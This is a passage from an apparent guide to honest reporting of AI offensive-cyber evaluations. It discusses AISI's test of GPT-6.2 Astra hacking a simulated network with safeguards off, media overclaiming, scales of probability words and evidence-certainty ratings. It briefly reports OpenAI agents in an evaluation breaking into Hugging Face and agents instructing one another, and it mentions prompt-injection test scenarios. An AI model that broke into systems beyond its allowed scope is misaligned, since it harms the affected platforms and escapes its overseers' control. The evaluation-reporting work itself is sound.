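Several limits that AISI disclosed made the attack easier than it would be in practice. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against hacking. The network had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. AISI also turned off some Windows protections that didn't work well in its simulation. One of these, Credential Guard, makes it harder to steal password hashes from memory, so its absence could matter in a test whose goal was to recover a hash. The software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.

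AISI also misconfigured a router, which let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network and reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. Mathur quotes AISI describing this as "assumed compromise", the term security testers use when an attacker starts with a foothold inside. The models had no login credentials and still had to find their own way to the administrator's hash, but the test doesn't show that they could have got in from outside. In the next version, AISI plans to strengthen the isolation and test the models from both inside and outside the network.

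Other limits mean the models may be able to do more than the test showed. AISI says that better scaffolding, larger budgets or a human directing the agent could have improved the results. It also didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

AISI concluded that its findings "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling" (quoted in The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). This is right for what the models can do on the range as AISI configured it, but not for the network AISI meant to build. The router fault and the missing protections helped the models, so the success rate could fall once these are corrected. A lower bound applies only to the conditions under which it was measured. AISI's sentence would have been safer with the words "on this range, from this starting position".

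The narrow goal and the unusual network limit what the finding shows about real companies, which could be easier or harder to attack than Zero Energy. Zero Energy's network is small and runs entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations now use cloud services to manage logins. It also has no real users who might fall for a trick, and no forgotten old systems.

### Which qualifiers survived

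AISI worded its main finding carefully. It wrote that the models could compromise "a more secure network without human help" by paths that AISI had not intentionally placed there. "More secure" is relative to AISI's earlier range, The Last Ones, and "intentionally" allows for the router fault. AISI also put the warning about disabled safeguards in the same paragraph as the result.

The title of the NCSC's response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), has no qualifiers, but the text includes Haigh's two cautions, about hardened organisations and capable security teams. Infosecurity Magazine quotes them in *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

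News articles varied a lot in what they kept from Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The table compares the paper's opening with the accounts in Help Net Security, The Jakarta Post and Engadget.

| Account | Time given for GPT-6.2 Astra | Safeguards off | No human defenders | Router fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help Net Security | Median | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Thesis9 | Fastest | Kept | Kept | Kept |
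| The Jakarta Post | Fastest, without saying so | Kept | Kept | Omitted |
| Engadget | Fastest in the headline, both in the text | Kept | Omitted | Omitted |

All four articles kept the qualifier that AISI had placed beside the result. Two left out the router fault, which takes longer to explain. Four articles are too few to show that the qualifier was kept because of its position, but a report writer loses nothing by putting the most important limits next to the result.

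Engadget and Constantin (2026) both used the fastest run in their headlines, reporting that the model beat the test "in five hours". Constantin's article, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, does mention in its summary line that the safeguards were off. Five hours is accurate for one of the 12 runs, but half of them took more than 15 hours.

Reporting the fastest time can be reasonable, because an attacker could start 12 copies of the agent at once and needs only one to succeed, so a defender may have to plan for five hours. But the reported cost should then cover all 12 runs. The fastest run cost $50, and if the other 11 had been spending at about the same rate, all 12 would have cost roughly $600 by the time the first one finished. As with any best score, a report that gives the fastest time should also give the number of runs.

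Mathur's article included the router fault and the median cost, but wrongly described Zero Energy as a "small, weakly defended company network" with stronger security controls. AISI had used almost the same words for The Last Ones, an older test, in the paragraph before it introduced Zero Energy. Writers who need to describe an older test should probably do so well away from the new result.

Listing all of AISI's limits in one sentence would make it unreadable, so the sentence should include only those that would change a reader's decision. Disabled safeguards matter to anyone worried about misuse of the public product. The lack of defenders matters to a company with a security team, and the starting position matters to one that relies on keeping intruders out. The missing software updates can go in the body of the report, since many real networks are also behind on updates.

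### Advice that needs less evidence than the headline

The NCSC's advice doesn't depend on most of these details. Haigh told organisations to take systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, fix vulnerabilities within hours, watch continuously for intruders, and treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He acknowledged that the protective measures weren't new. They would be worth taking even if the models succeeded much less often against real companies, because they also work against human attackers. An adviser can therefore act on a finding that is too limited to support the headline.

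Haigh's forecast that open-weight models would have abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027 needs more evidence. He reasoned that they trail the leading models by four to six months. AISI found that one open-weight model, GLM-5.2, performed about as well as the best hacking models released four months before it. AISI's wording is a good example to follow because it includes the names of the two older models (Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex) and the test conditions, which were 70 narrow tasks, five attempts at each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. These details also help readers see why the result may not hold for longer tasks. The median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times that limit, and a model can keep up on short tasks while falling behind on long ones.

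### Stating the limits of access

AISI built Zero Energy and could examine everything in it. Outside investigators often see only what a developer shows them, so their reports also have to describe their access. METR did this in August 2026, when it investigated how OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR disclosed that it had spent six days on site and studied only a restricted period. It also included a statement about redactions and warned that some of the analysis came from a language model and might be misleading.

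Each of these limits reduces what a reader can conclude when METR didn't find something. Suppose an incident lasted 30 days and the investigators could read the records of ten. If the agents did something forbidden on one day, and each day was equally likely, the investigators would have a one in three chance of having that day's records. If they relied on a language model that detects half of such events, their chance of finding it would fall to one in six. If they found nothing, they could accurately write "We found no such behaviour in the records we examined", but "The agents did not behave in this way" would be a guess.

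Limited access does little to weaken a positive finding. If investigators find a genuine message in which one agent gives instructions to another, they have shown that this happened, however short their visit was. The message may still be unrepresentative, so investigators with partial access should be more cautious about stating how often something happened than about stating that it happened.

A developer who chooses the records and the dates can steer the outcome. Disclosing this doesn't fix the problem, but it lets readers see which conclusions the developer could have influenced. When describing redactions, investigators should state who could remove material, on what grounds, and whether they would have published the same conclusions if nothing had been removed. They should also state how many of the language model's findings people checked against the original records.

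### Words for likelihood and confidence

Evaluators often can't calculate a probability for the claim that readers care about most, so they describe its likelihood in words. According to Help Net Security, Haigh called it "perhaps likely" that today's best models, working alone, could break into a portion of Britain's company networks, given how these are usually protected. This opinion is reasonable, but almost nothing could prove it wrong, because the portion could be one network in a thousand or one in two, and "perhaps likely" could mean anything from 30% to 80%.

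Other fields have tried to fix the meaning of such words. Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which sets the standards for analysis in American intelligence agencies, contains one scale, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses another when it assesses climate research. The scales share several words but define them differently.

| Word | ICD 203 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
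| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance (ICD 203); about as likely as not (IPCC) | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |

An event with a 40% chance is "unlikely" under ICD 203, the standard for American intelligence analysts, and "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's scale, which climate scientists use. The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely", whereas ICD 203's ranges share only their endpoints.

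British government analysts use a third scale, on which "unlikely" means roughly 25–35% and "highly likely" roughly 80–90%. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) describes AI as unlikely to fundamentally change the goals of hostile actors and highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. If the NCSC was using that scale, it was allowing at least a one in four chance that AI does fundamentally change those goals, which few readers would guess from "unlikely".

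Research confirms that readers are bad at guessing what probability a phrase is meant to convey. Sherman Kent, a founder of American intelligence analysis, described an early case in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*. A 1951 official estimate called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When Kent later asked the colleagues who had agreed on this wording what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

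David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por (2009) gave people sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probabilities the words conveyed. The answers were generally closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, with "very likely" read as less likely and "very unlikely" as more likely. Giving people the IPCC's table of definitions didn't solve the problem. Printing the numbers beside the words in each sentence worked better, and a later study by Budescu and colleagues in 24 countries found the same. A security report should include the range every time it uses such a word, as in "likely (55–80%)", and not just define the words in a glossary at the front.

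A probability is different from the quality of the evidence behind it. ICD 203 treats the two separately and does not allow analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. The IPCC also rates confidence on a separate five-level scale, based on the quality of the evidence and how far it agrees.

GRADE, a system that medical researchers use to rate evidence about treatments, deals only with this second question. It has four levels of certainty, from high to very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and reviewers can lower the rating for any of five reasons, which have close parallels in security testing.

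| Reason to lower certainty in GRADE | Parallel in a security evaluation |
|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Cheating, or a scoring program that accepts wrong answers |
| Inconsistency | The agent succeeds on one cyber range and fails on a similar one |
| Indirectness | The test network differs from the networks the claim is about |
| Imprecision | Few runs or few tasks |
| Publication bias | The developer tested other variants and didn't report them |

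Under this approach, two claims based on the same Zero Energy runs get different ratings. The claim that GPT-6.2 Astra can take over the range as AISI configured it deserves a high certainty rating. The claim that it can take over well-defended companies would lose a level or two for indirectness, because the range had no defenders, and perhaps another for imprecision, because there was only one network.

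An evaluator could word the first claim this way: "GPT-6.2 Astra would very likely (about 93%) succeed in another run on this range. We have high confidence in this estimate because it is based on 12 runs under the same conditions." The 93% comes from the simple Bayesian method described earlier, which gives 13/14 after 12 successes in 12 runs. For the second claim, the evaluator might decline to give a number and write, "We can't estimate how often the model would succeed against companies with a security team, because we haven't tested it against one." This is more useful than "possibly".

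### Six overclaims and how to correct them

The first and third rows of the table use AISI's results, and the second uses Trajectory Labs' test of Claude models in auto mode. The other rows are invented.

| Type of finding | Overclaim | Supportable wording |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | "AI can now break into any hardened company in five hours." | "With its safeguards disabled, GPT-6.2 Astra took over a simulated company network in all 12 runs, in a median of 15.4 hours. The network had no human defenders, and a router fault gave the model a starting position inside it." |
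| Failed attempt | "Hidden instructions can't hijack this agent." | "None of 72 attack scenarios succeeded in ten attempts each. The 95% upper bound for similar scenarios is 4.1%. The testers had tuned the attacks on an older model, and the result doesn't cover other kinds of attack." |
| Comparison | "Open models are four months behind at hacking." | "On 70 narrow tasks, with five attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. We did not compare them on longer attacks." |
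| Private test | "The agent scored 60% in a secret independent test." | "The developer submitted 20 versions, and the best solved 60 of 100 private tasks. We then gave that version 100 new private tasks, and it solved 51." |
| Unfinished run | "The agent failed to take over the network." | "The agent had completed 24 of 32 steps when it reached its limit of 50 million tokens. We don't know whether it would have finished with a larger budget." |
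| Conditional verdict | "The agent has passed its security review." | "Release 4.2 may draft replies to customers until 31 March 2027, provided that attachments stay switched off and an employee approves each reply. Nobody has yet retested the supplier's repair to attachments." |
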